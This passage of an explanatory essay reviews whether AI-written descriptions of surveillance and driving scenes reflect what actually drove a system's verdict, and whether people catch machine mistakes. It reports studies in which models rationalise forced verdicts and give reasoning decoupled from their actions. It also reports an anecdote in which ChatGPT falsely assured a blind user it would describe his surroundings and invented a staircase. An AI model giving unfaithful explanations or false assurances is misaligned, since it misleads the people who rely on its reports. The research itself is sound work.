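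Gkountouras and Titov tested the method on seven sets of mostly mathematical problems with pictures, and allowed no clarification during the test. Average accuracy rose from 39.0% to 43.4% with captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and from 39.3% to 42.6% with captions from InternVL3-2B, although the score on one of the seven sets fell slightly with InternVL3-2B. In a separate run that allowed clarification, the second model's requests for it fell by up to 39%. They also report that the three-level reward worked better than a simple reward for right answers.

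These gains are modest, and a geometry diagram is far easier to describe completely than a dark loading dock. Mathematics problems also have a known right answer, so the software can calculate the reward automatically. To do the same, a monitoring company would need reliable records of which alarms were real. However, it could collect the questions that guards ask after reading an alert. If they keep asking whether there is a vehicle at the dock, the system should mention vehicles without being asked.

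## Whether the description reflects what the system acted on

Researchers were asking whether machine explanations reflect a system's real reasons well before vision-language models could monitor a loading dock. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks and colleagues built a network that explained a classifier's decisions about photographs of birds. The network received the picture and the species the classifier had chosen, and its training rewarded sentences that mentioned features typical of that species and not of others. Its explanations were meant to show how the evidence in the picture fitted the classifier's answer, not how the classifier had reached it. A dock system built this way would receive the clip and the verdict "intrusion", and its training would push it to mention whatever usually marks an intrusion, such as a crowbar.

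In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to tie explanations more closely to the causes of a car's actions. Their controller, a network that set the car's speed and direction, used an attention map, which gives some parts of the picture more weight than others. A second network wrote the explanations. In some versions, its attention had to match the controller's, so that an explanation for braking would draw on the part of the road that had affected the braking. In another version, it could draw on any part of the picture, and Kim and colleagues called these explanations rationalisations. But matching the attention maps only makes both networks draw on the same part of the picture. If the controller brakes because of a truck's red lights, the second network can still write that the car braked because the truck was turning.

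Later researchers have relied more on experiments, in which they change one thing and measure what happens to the verdict.

### Changing the scene

A tester can start by running the system on a clip and recording the verdict, then erasing from every frame the object that the alert names and running the system again. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with models that drive cars. In every camera view, they outlined the object that the model's written reasoning gave as the reason for a manoeuvre, and used an image-editing program to replace it with background. They chose a program that also removes shadows, reflections and glare, because a model could infer an erased car from the red glow of its tail lights.

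If erasing the pipe from the dock clip clears the alarm, something in those pixels contributed to it. This doesn't show that the system treated the pipe as a crowbar, or that the description played any part in the alarm. A detector and a separate captioning model could both have reacted to the same pipe. If the alarm persists, the pipe wasn't necessary, but it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. A man at a door at 2:10 a.m. might be enough to set off the alarm without the pipe, which the tester can check by erasing him too.

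Any edit can change a model's output, so a careful tester also erases an object of the same size that the alert doesn't mention, such as a bin. Benchmarks like AnomGround can't replace this test because they check only whether a system has located the right participants.

### Changing the text

The tester can also edit the description and leave the clip unchanged. This is worth doing only if the verdict could depend on the description, which rules out descriptions written after the verdict.

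A model may react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore measured each edit against a paraphrase:

effect of meaning = change after a false description − change after a paraphrase

Suppose the dock system gives "a man is forcing a door with a crowbar" a suspicion score of 0.80. The paraphrase "a man is using a crowbar to force a door" scores 0.77, a change of 0.03. "A man is unloading a pipe from a van" scores 0.30, a change of 0.50. The difference between the two changes, 0.47, is the effect of meaning, so the verdict depends heavily on the description's meaning. The pipe description happens to be the true one, but the result would be the same if every description were wrong, because the test measures whether the system uses the text.

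The test doesn't show why the model wrote "crowbar". A small effect is also harder to interpret when the system has both the images and the text, because it may reach the same verdict from either one.

### Predicting the verdict

A third approach is to give guards the description without the verdict and ask them to guess the verdict. If they can do this reliably, they have a good idea of when the system will raise an alarm, which is useful in itself. But a model that already has the verdict can write a description to fit it, and the guards will then guess correctly even though the description had no influence on the verdict.

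*Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* tests systems including one in which a small classifier gives the verdict and a separate model writes the caption. On its own, the captioning model wrote text that agreed with the verdict only 43.2% of the time. When the researchers forced the opposite of the original verdict into the start of the text, the model justified that opposite verdict 94.4% of the time, according to a language model that graded the results. A vendor could therefore make the verdict and caption in each alert agree by giving the captioning model the verdict first.

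In the researchers' own method, one model produces both the verdict and the explanation, and it justified the forced verdict in only 36.7% of cases. They attribute the low rate to this shared pathway, but that can't be the whole reason. The same model also produced both before they adapted it, and it justified the forced verdict 86.1% of the time. The extra training must have made much of the difference, so a buyer can't assume that a description is faithful just because one model wrote the whole message.

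### A verdict computed from sentences

Some designs make the link between text and verdict part of the calculation, as Cerberus does with its captions. Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, describe a system for a fixed camera that compares descriptions of current activity with descriptions of normal activity at the same place. It works as follows:

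1. An object detector finds the people and things in a frame, and a tracker follows them for 30 frames, or about a second.
2. The software pairs objects that are close together and so may be interacting. It estimates their depth from how high they are in the picture.
3. For each pair, and for each object without a partner, it crops the same area from two frames a second apart and draws red rectangles around the objects.
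4. A vision-language model receives the two crops and writes a simple sentence about what the objects are doing.
5. A smaller network turns the sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors.

During set-up, the system goes through ordinary footage and builds a collection of normal sentences. It adds a sentence only if it differs enough from all those already in the collection, which keeps out near-duplicates. When the system is in use, it scores each new sentence by its distance from the closest normal one:

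score = 1 − highest similarity to any normal sentence

Suppose the dock's collection contains "a man is unloading boxes from a van" and "a man is walking past a door". The crowbar sentence might have similarities of 0.2 and 0.5 to these, so its score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the guard changes it to "a man is unloading a pipe from a van", the similarities might be 0.85 and 0.2, and the score falls to 0.15. If the alarm threshold is 0.4, the edit clears the alarm.

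The complete explanation for an alarm is therefore a pair of sentences. In one case, the system described an anomaly as "The person is crouching down on the ground", and the closest normal sentence was "The person is walking across the grass." The pair shows what the system treated as different, but not whether the person was really crouching.

The results depend on which model writes the sentences. When Mumcu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemma 3, the score for locating anomalies in the picture rose from 19% to 24%. They attribute the increase to Gemma's more detailed sentences.

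The text may explain the score, but the score is often wrong. On ComplexVAD, a set of videos of a busy street crossing, the system reached a frame-level AUC of 61%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would get 50%. The best competing method reached 60%.

Mumcu and colleagues got 63% by combining their system with an older one that compares objects' size, position, path and pose. The combined system calculates a distance for each attribute, including the text, and uses the largest as the score. If the man's path across the dock is more unusual than anything in the sentence, the score depends only on the path. The combined system is slightly more accurate, but its text no longer explains every alarm. A designer could fix this by displaying which attribute had the largest distance.

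Mumcu and colleagues also had five people rate explanations of ten anomalous clips. The raters watched each clip and saw two unlabelled descriptions, one by a person and one by the system. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each description explained why the event was anomalous. The human descriptions averaged 4.2 and the system's averaged 3.8, with more variation. These ratings suggest that the system's descriptions are informative, although ten clips is a very small sample. They aren't evidence that the descriptions reflect what the system acted on, which comes from the system's design.

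### Ratings that don't measure faithfulness

*LATERN*, a system by Piehl and Ye, shows how an explanation can do well in ratings while contributing little to the verdict. Piehl and Ye (2026), in *LATERN*, split a video into short segments. For each one, a vision-language model gives a verdict of 0 or 1 and writes an explanation. Software then counts words in the explanation that suggest an anomaly and words that deny one, and calculates:

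evidence = α × verdict + γ × suggestive words − δ × denying words

The Greek letters are fixed weights. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation, and replacing "forcing" with "unloading" could change the score. But when Piehl and Ye removed both word counts, the AUC fell only from 87.63% to 87.36% on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos of crimes and accidents. When they removed the model's verdict instead, the AUC fell to 67.02%. The words may still have decided the result for some clips, which an average would not show.

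The same system can also give the model a written summary of earlier footage before it judges a segment, and this text had more influence. Unchecked summaries reduced the AUC from 86.42% to 84.72%, while summaries that passed a check against the current images raised it slightly, to 86.68%. Text that a model receives before its verdict can evidently make the verdict less accurate, so a false "crowbar" in a dock system's summary might affect later alarms too.

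Piehl and Ye used three measures to assess what they call faithful explainability on 200 examples. People chose which of several explanations best described the event while staying true to the visible evidence, and they preferred LATERN's account of the whole event 80.5% of the time. A language model also classified the event, for example as burglary or arson, from the explanation alone. It was right for 27.91% of LATERN's explanations, compared with 24.62% of explanations of only the most anomalous segment. LATERN's explanations were also shorter, averaging 46.6 tokens compared with 68.9.

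None of these measures involves changing something and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose the dock alarm goes off whenever someone is at the door after midnight, and a captioning model adds "a man is forcing a door with a crowbar". The reader would guess "burglary" at once, although there was no burglary and the alarm was triggered by someone being at the door after midnight. The raters would probably notice that the crowbar was invented, because they were comparing the text with the evidence, but their preference ratings still wouldn't reveal the midnight rule.

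Other researchers use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy. *AnomalyJev* (2026) uses it for whether the checkable details in an explanation are correct. A model that gave only its verdict, with no details, would rank first or second on this measure. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) calls its explanations largely faithful to the detector's decisions because they match the true type of anomaly in 73.8% of cases. The explanations may well be faithful, since they reuse the scores that the detector computes, but this figure doesn't test that because it compares them with the actual anomaly rather than with the detector's decisions. Buyers who see a faithfulness score should find out what the researchers changed in the test that produced it.

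### Auditing a detector that uses no text

Many video anomaly detectors don't describe the video in words. A network such as CLIP turns the video into vectors, called features, and the detector turns these into a score. Editing a caption reveals nothing about such a detector, so D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) edit the features instead in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*.

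They first had a vision-language model list the agents in each video, their actions and the outcomes. A video of the dock might give "contractor", "carries a pipe" and "delivery", linked in that order. They trained a network to predict these linked lists, or graphs, from the features alone. Then they trained a second network to add noise to the features and rebuild them with the graph as a guide. Once trained, it can also rebuild the features from an altered graph, for example one that lacks the contractor and everything he does. The detector itself stays unchanged, and the audit measures how much its performance drops:

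Δ = AUC with the full graph − AUC with the altered graph

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev audited seven detectors. For the six that they tested with CLIP features, they found these losses on UCF-Crime:

| Change | AUC points lost |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding the features with the full graph | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| Removing randomly chosen items from the graph | −1.45 to 1.13 |
| Removing the same number of items that lead to outcomes | 4.23 to 6.78 |
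| Replacing the scene's content with false content | 4.03 to 37.52 |

Rebuilding the features did almost no harm by itself. The random removals changed the features about as much as removing the chains that led to outcomes, but affected the detectors far less. This suggests that the detectors depend on what happens in a scene and don't merely react to disturbed features.

The audit also distinguished detectors that look similar on ordinary benchmarks. DSANet and UR-DMU had AUCs of 89.44% and 85.05% on the original features, but false content lowered DSANet's AUC by 37.52 points and UR-DMU's by only 4.03.

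This audit describes a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, so a guard couldn't use it to explain a particular alarm. It also can't show whether a detector relies on the background. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained the graph network to treat the removal of background items as unimportant, so the near-zero effect of removing them isn't evidence of how the detector treats the background. This limitation matters because earlier work they cite found that detectors do use the background as a cue. At the dock, for example, the detector might be reacting to an open gate behind the contractor.

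The graphs are also uncertain. Three vision-language models mostly agreed about which agents and actions were in a video, but they linked them in largely different ways. The result also depends on one training choice. When D'Amicantonio and Bondarev stopped training the graph network to distinguish graphs that lacked their outcome chains, removing those chains had no more effect than removing random items. The audit is better evidence than a caption written afterwards, but a team that made different choices could arrive at a different account of the same detector.

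Another test used Holmes-VAU, which produces both an anomaly score and an explanation. For each of three videos, the system was prompted to describe what would be anomalous without some part of the scene, such as the wind in a video of a storm. The explanation changed for two of the videos, but for the storm it still named a tornado. The scores stayed nearly the same in all three. In one case, the explanation given under the normal prompt mentioned a car accident, while the score stayed below 0.2 throughout. Three videos are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that a system can describe a serious event in words while giving it a low anomaly score.

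### Written reasoning in self-driving cars

Researchers have tested written reasoning most thoroughly in self-driving cars, where several recent models write an account of the road before producing a path. The wording can influence the path in these models, but tests are needed to show whether it does.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of a driving model with different inputs and outputs and scored their plans out of 100 in simulation. The version that wrote out its reasoning and received both camera images and text giving the car's speed, recent path and route scored 92.4. The score was 92.6 without the reasoning, and 92.5 without either the reasoning or the images. But the version that wrote its reasoning from the images alone scored only 79.2. Replacing the decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene gave a score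 of 92.2.

In a further test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned direction reversed too, but in every sample they inspected, the reasoning still correctly supported the original direction. They propose the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", which holds that training produces reasoning as a by-product that doesn't cause the plan. A car usually keeps doing what it was doing a second ago, so its recent path is an unusually good shortcut for planning. A dock system has no exact equivalent, but it might learn to rely on the time of night.

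Song and colleagues mostly compared models they had trained themselves, while Manalu and colleagues tested four published models. They edited each model's reasoning and compared how far the planned path moved with how far it moved when they blanked the cameras. For example, rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision shifted its path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is about 19% of the 3.28-metre shift from blanking the cameras.

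The first three columns of figures below give such percentages. For scenes where the reasoning specified left or right, the last column gives how often the path ended on that side.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19.0% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 93% |
| ORION | 7.4% | −0.7% | 0.9% | too few scenes |
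| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 14.9% | 2.2% | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 46% |

AutoVLA's reasoning predicts the car's path well, but changing what it says has little effect on that path. Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless full stops has a larger effect, which suggests that the model depends more on having some text in that position than on what the text says. The images and driving instructions probably determine both the reasoning and the path. In Alpamayo-1.5, the meaning of the reasoning affects the path more than in any of the other models, yet the side it states matches the actual one no more often than chance. The two models would therefore rank differently depending on whether a test measured only prediction or only the effect of edits.

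The last column is a fairly crude measure, because a car that moves left around a stopped truck and then returns to its lane could end up on either side of where it started.

When Manalu and colleagues erased objects from the camera images, the models' reasoning no longer mentioned them, so the reasoning depended on the scene. But the path didn't always change when the reasoning did. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same. At the dock, the equivalent would be the description changing from "crowbar" to "empty hands" while the alarm continues.

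Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested 13 models on questions about what affects a car's behaviour, such as whether it would have driven on if a green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly. How well a model answered had almost no correlation with how accurately it planned a path. This is weaker evidence than an edit, because comparing models doesn't show what any one of them used. The researchers also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasoning in a single scene, and its path didn't change at all. Manalu and colleagues found an average effect over 349 driving events, so this scene may be one where the reasoning didn't matter.

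One possible remedy is to reward a model in training when its written reasoning is consistent with the manoeuvre it selects. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that does this. The reward should reduce obvious contradictions, such as reasoning that argues for a left turn before the car turns right. But a model could earn the same reward by choosing the manoeuvre first and fitting the reasoning to it, so researchers would still need to test whether editing the reasoning changes the manoeuvre.

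### Reading the network from inside

Researchers can try to describe what happens inside the network instead of relying on what the system writes about a scene. An early example is MILAN, which MIT researchers led by Evan Hernandez presented in 2022. Zewe (2022) explains in *Demystifying Machine-Learning Systems* how MILAN writes descriptions of single neurons, the small units whose combined activity produces a network's output.

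MILAN first runs thousands of images through the network and collects the regions that activate a particular neuron most strongly. It then looks for a description with high pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely a description is for these regions than for images in general:

PMI = log [ P(description given the regions) ÷ P(description) ]

This scoring favours specific descriptions. "Dog" may fit many neurons in a network that classifies animals, so it scores low for any one of them. Hernandez gives "the left side of ears on German shepherds" as an example of the detail the team wanted.

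The researchers used the descriptions in three ways. They removed neurons to see which mattered most, and found that those whose descriptions combined very different things, such as vases and fossils, mattered less. They also found that some neurons in networks trained on photographs with blurred faces still responded to faces. Lastly, they identified and removed neurons that had picked up misleading patterns in the training data, which raised accuracy by 5% on images with such patterns.

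A MILAN description summarises what activates a neuron across many images. If a neuron in the dock system were described as "long metal tools", the description wouldn't show that the neuron caused tonight's alarm. To check that, a tester would have to switch the neuron off, run the clip again and see whether the alarm still went off. Some of MILAN's descriptions were vague, and others mislabelled concepts it hadn't learned.

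A network's internal activity can also contain information that its answers don't use. *Representation–Behavior Alignment* measured this in Qwen3.5-9B on a collection of violent videos, using average precision, which is high when the abnormal frames are at the top of the ranking. The model's own choice between "Normal" and "Abnormal" reached 0.73. A simple classifier trained on the same internal activity, with only whole-video labels, reached 0.88. A model like this could represent the pipe correctly and still give the verdict "intrusion". Its description wouldn't reveal that, but a tool that worked from its internal activity might.

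Newer tools go further than MILAN and translate a model's internal activity into text. These translations are also machine descriptions, so they can contain hallucinations and omissions. They are harder to check than captions, because a guard can open the clip to look for a crowbar but has no footage of what the network represented. Testers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as the translation predicts.

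## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Guards judge an alert from the message, what they know about the dock, and usually the clip. They can't erase a pipe from the footage and run the system again, or inspect a network's internal activity. The description and the verdict can each be wrong, and a guard who believes "a man is forcing a door with a crowbar" will probably accept "intrusion" as well. Sceptics expect fluent sentences to make guards more likely to accept mistakes, while supporters expect sentences to help guards notice mistakes they would miss if they saw only a score.

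Researchers have tested both predictions mostly on other tasks, such as diagnosing robots, reading X-rays and checking alerts about attacks on drones. Guards who read descriptions of surveillance footage are in a different position, so before applying the results to them, it helps to know what each experiment asked people to do and whether the text those people read was true.

### Working out why a robot has stopped

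Text helped most clearly when people had to find out what had gone wrong with a robot. In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) showed each of 45 online participants twelve videos of a simulated household robot failing at a task. One group got no explanation. Another was told only which action had failed, such as detecting an object, and a third was also told why, for example because something was blocking the robot's view. Both kinds of explanation made finding a fix feel easier, but people who were told why the action failed chose the right fix significantly more often than either of the other groups.

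A year later, Das, Banerjee and Chernova ran a larger study, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021). They simulated 30 failures by combining five objects with six causes, such as an object hidden from view, an object out of reach or a faulty controller. They analysed the answers of 70 people, after excluding ten others who had diagnosed every failure in the first round correctly and so probably weren't novices.

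Each participant first diagnosed six failures with no explanation, using short animations and three views of the robot's final position. Each then diagnosed twelve more, and one group still got no explanation. The other four learned which action had failed, and three of these also learned the reason, the last thing the robot had done successfully, or both. In the fullest version, people read that the robot had finished scanning its surroundings but couldn't find the object because it was hidden from view.

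Das and colleagues measured how much each person's score improved between the two rounds. People who learned the reason for the failure improved more at identifying its cause than people who learned only the failed action or nothing. People who learned the history, meaning what the robot had last done, also improved more than people given no explanation. Explanations with both the reason and the history worked best, especially for internal faults, which the pictures didn't show. The evidence was weaker for choosing the right fix. People given reasons or history did better than people given no explanation, but the overall tests of reasons and history were not statistically significant.

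The researchers wrote all of these explanations by hand, and all were true. Somebody who reads that an object is hidden from view already has most of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a correct account of a machine's failure, but not that they would notice an incorrect one. A comparable explanation at the dock would be that the system couldn't identify the object in the man's hands because the picture was too dark. The guard could then turn on a light or walk over.

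Das and colleagues also trained a network to write the explanations. The ten versions they trained gave the right explanation about 82% of the time on average in an office that wasn't in the training data. They used the best version in an experiment with 41 people. Its explanations helped people identify causes about as well as the handwritten ones did. People who saw them were also better at choosing a fix than people who saw no explanation, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.06). Each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the handwritten and machine-written explanations. The researchers didn't report how people did when the network's explanation was wrong, which is the result that would matter most to a guard.

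Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, used recordings of a real robot. Their system, RONAR, writes a running account of the robot's work from its camera images, the positions of its joints and its task plan. Twenty-four participants examined four recordings in which the robot failed while carrying a cup to a sink. They used four interfaces:

- the video alone
- the video with graphs of all the sensor readings
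- the video with selected frames and the robot's current step
- the same, with RONAR's narration added

Each participant used every interface once, each time with a different failure. They said when the failure happened and explained it in a sentence or two, while an observer timed them with a stopwatch. People were much faster with the narration than with the video alone, and at least as accurate. The extra data in the graphs of sensor readings didn't make them more accurate than the video alone.

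One case shows that the benefit came from information the camera didn't capture. The robot's arm had caught on a chair, but the camera view didn't show this, and most participants thought the robot couldn't find the sink. RONAR's narration included data from the joints and wheels, which showed that the arm was slightly extended and that the robot was moving quickly while turning. Even a careful viewer couldn't have got this from the picture. A description of the dock usually comes from the same footage that the guard can open, so it has less to add. It could add information missing from the footage if the system also had a sensor on the door and the description included the fact that the door had stayed shut.

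The participants in Wang and colleagues' study also knew that something had gone wrong in every recording. A guard reading an alert doesn't know whether it contains a mistake, and has to decide how hard to look for one.

### Right and wrong advice about X-rays

The machine's text did harm in an experiment where some of its advice was wrong. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the software suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged it definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers selected the X-rays so that the suggestions were right 70% of the time.

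Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: with the AI's suggestion alone, or with the suggestion plus a heat map, a written explanation, or both. They believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. The software chose each finding first, then used it as part of the input for writing the explanation. The explanations therefore resembled captions that a model writes after an alarm, when it already has the verdict.

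Three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much of its explanation was medically correct, from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a better half and a worse half, which gives four combinations with right and wrong suggestions. The last column below applies these combinations to the dock.

| Advice | Explanation | Name | At the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
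| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | "Intrusion" for the pipe delivery, because of a broken window that isn't there |
| Wrong | Good | Misleading | "Intrusion" for the pipe delivery, because a man is at the door with a long metal object |
| Right | Poor | Confusing | "Intrusion" for a real burglary, because a dog is near the bins |
| Right | Good | Convincing | "Intrusion" for a real burglary, because a man is levering the door open |

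An explanation can be entirely true and still make a wrong verdict more believable. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively good, study participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the advice than when they had no explanation. A guard who opens the clip and confirms that it shows a man with a long metal object may feel that they have verified the whole alert, even though the man is making a delivery and not intruding.

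When the suggestions were wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map alone. The same readiness to agree helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, making participants with text alone 6.6 points more accurate than those with a heat map alone and 5.7 points more accurate than those with both. Over all the cases, the gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. Text alone made people agree with the advice more often, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

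Combining text with a heat map improved people's judgement when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone, and 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone. But in the misleading and confusing cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with the combination, although the second drop was not quite significant. Heat maps therefore reduced the over-reliance that text caused, but could still mislead people.

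A bad heat map may have helped because its error is easy to see. If the map highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can tell at a glance that this is a strange reason to suspect a lung infection. When participants rightly rejected the advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less correct the maps were, but they didn't do this with text. A box meant to mark the object in the contractor's hands might give the same kind of warning if it surrounded the van's bumper instead.

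The crowbar sentence shows a limit of the four categories. Experts who had studied the clip would rate it as a poor explanation of a wrong verdict, which should make it revealing. But a guard who finds it plausible and doesn't open the clip won't notice the mistake. Kayser and colleagues' participants, by contrast, always had the X-ray in front of them and had some training in how to read it.

Participants' preferences were a bad guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked the text version first and the heat-map version last. They estimated the heat-map model to be 17% less accurate than the text model, though both had the same accuracy. A company that asked its guards which interface they liked could easily end up choosing the text version, which made participants worst at rejecting false alarms.

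Participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and a heat map. At that rate, the extra information would add about seven minutes to a guard's work over 60 alerts, which seems acceptable. More worryingly, people spent no longer on cases with poor explanations than on cases with good ones, so they generally didn't slow down and look again when the text was wrong.

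The experiment took place online, in one session, with far more wrong advice than a hospital would accept. Some effects were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, though the benefit of combining text with heat maps in the matching cases survived. A 2024 study by Morrison and colleagues had already examined imperfect written explanations with people identifying birds. According to Kayser and colleagues, it classed each explanation simply as correct or incorrect and didn't extend this to cases where the AI's answer was wrong, so it left out the misleading combination of a good explanation and a wrong answer.

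### Drone alerts: conversation or dashboard

In the X-ray experiment, the text and the heat maps contained different information, so the wording may not have been the only cause of the over-reliance. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, came closer to separating the effects of wording and information by giving people the same underlying analysis either on a dashboard or through a chatbot. However, the task didn't involve descriptions of scenes. The intrusions were cyberattacks on drones, such as fake signals or floods of network traffic, and the evidence was network and flight data.

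The 57 participants all had some experience of AI or machine learning. The researchers divided them into three equal groups. One saw the system's verdict with no explanation, one saw it with the dashboard, and one saw it with the chatbot. Everyone checked the same 20 alerts, of which 14 were right and six were wrong. The researchers included wrong alerts with high confidence scores and right alerts with low ones, so that participants could not use the score to spot mistakes.

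Participants recorded a decision before using their interface and another one afterwards. This made it possible to measure warranted and blind reliance separately:

warranted reliance = times a person switched to the system's right answer ÷ times the person started out wrong and the system was right

self-reliance = times a person kept a right answer ÷ times the person started out right and the system was wrong

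A low self-reliance score means that people often gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is blind reliance.

| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Warranted reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

In this experiment, people made better decisions with explanations from either interface than with the verdict alone. But accepting every verdict would have given the right answer for 14 of the 20 alerts (70%), and the chatbot group did barely better. When its members started with the right answer and the system was wrong, they kept their answer only 11% of the time on average. They rated the chatbot as slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated the dashboard.

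Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's coherent answers made it easier to accept a conclusion without inspecting the data. This is plausible, but the evidence that the chatbot and dashboard groups differed is weaker than it looks from the averages. Each group had 19 people. Of the six wrong alerts, the self-reliance score counts only those a person had first judged correctly, so one person's score could depend on one or two alerts. The significance tests also compared all three groups at once, which doesn't establish that the chatbot group differed from the dashboard group.

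Nguyen and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people stop and verify the evidence before they decide. These participants had already recorded their own decision before they saw the explanation, and most of them still abandoned it, so asking people to commit first may not be enough. A guard who thinks "that's the plumber" and then reads a confidently worded paragraph about forced entry might do the same. Making the guard open the clip and answer a specific question, such as whether the door moves, would probably help more.

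### Mistakes that people can see

People are much better at noticing wrong text when they understand the scene and can watch it themselves. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people short simulated videos of a self-driving car that explained its actions aloud and on its dashboard. Each person watched nine situations in three versions. In the first version of one situation, the car correctly announced that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing the road. In the second, it gave the wrong reason, mentioning a cyclist. In the third, it also got its action wrong, announcing that it was merging right when it was slowing down.

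The car drove well and in exactly the same way each time, but wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in its driving ability. On a scale from 0 to 10, that confidence averaged 5.16 with correct explanations, 3.68 when only the reason was wrong, and 2.84 when both the action and the reason were wrong. The share of ratings in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control themselves fell from about 37% to 24% and then 16%.

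Kaufman and colleagues didn't ask anyone to point out the errors, but the ratings could hardly have fallen so far if people had missed them. It helped that everyone could compare all three versions of a situation. The researchers also argue that almost anybody can judge an explanation of driving, whereas judging a diagnosis or identifying a bird takes expertise. They cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and assumed the system was right.

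People who notice a mistake in a description can reject a system that is acting correctly. Suppose three men are breaking into the warehouse and the alert describes only one man and a dog. A guard who spots the error might conclude that the system is malfunctioning and dismiss a real burglary. This is Kayser and colleagues' confusing combination, in which the verdict is right but the description is wrong. The kind of error also matters, since confidence in the car fell by roughly another half a point when its false statement, if true, would have meant an accident.

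### Readers who cannot see the scene

A guard on patrol may get only the text of an alert, and an operator with dozens of feeds may have no time to open the clip. Both then rely on the machine's description, a little like blind people who use apps to describe their surroundings.

In *Say It My Way* (2026), Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues studied 11 blind people who used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. After a laboratory session, participants used the app in daily life for ten days, and the researchers collected 418 exchanges in all. Participants usually wrote very little, and the app replied with more than ten times as many words. They regarded most exchanges as successful, including 83% of those in which they asked brief follow-up questions. This figure can't account for errors that nobody noticed.

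Some of the errors participants caught contradicted what they already knew. One participant photographed a bag of salad and was told it expired in February 2024. "I knew it couldn't be that old," she told the researchers. Another was told that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90, and asked whether the label showed $69.99. But a few participants accepted wrong answers about objects with complicated layouts that they couldn't easily check, such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs.

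When the participants doubted an answer, they asked again, took another photograph or broke the question into smaller ones. One described the last method as slow but the only way to be sure. Questioning the app often produced a corrected answer, as it did with the dog bed. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't determine whether the app had processed the picture again or had merely agreed with the user, and a guard who asks a monitoring system "isn't that a pipe?" has the same problem.

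People using these systems can also end up doing little but repeating their questions. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, accompanied eight people, six of them blind and two with low vision, as they used ChatGPT's live video feature to identify products and find their way around. The feature answered questions well when the relevant object was in view and still, but it was much worse at offering information unprompted. One participant asked eighteen times whether ChatGPT could see an umbrella before she found one. Another rotated a spice bottle after ChatGPT had agreed to tell him when the label was readable, but it said nothing during the whole turn.

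Participants lost trust in ChatGPT when it responded as if they could see and asked them to check things by eye. It also gave them false reassurance. One participant suspected that ChatGPT would describe new things only if he asked, but it told him it could describe things as he moved the camera. He panned around the room and heard nothing. "See? It's lying to me," he said. ChatGPT also told one participant about a staircase behind her that didn't exist. Participants coped by treating its answers as one clue among several. One woman with some remaining vision found a building's entrance by listening for people coming through the door and heading for the bright area ChatGPT had mentioned.

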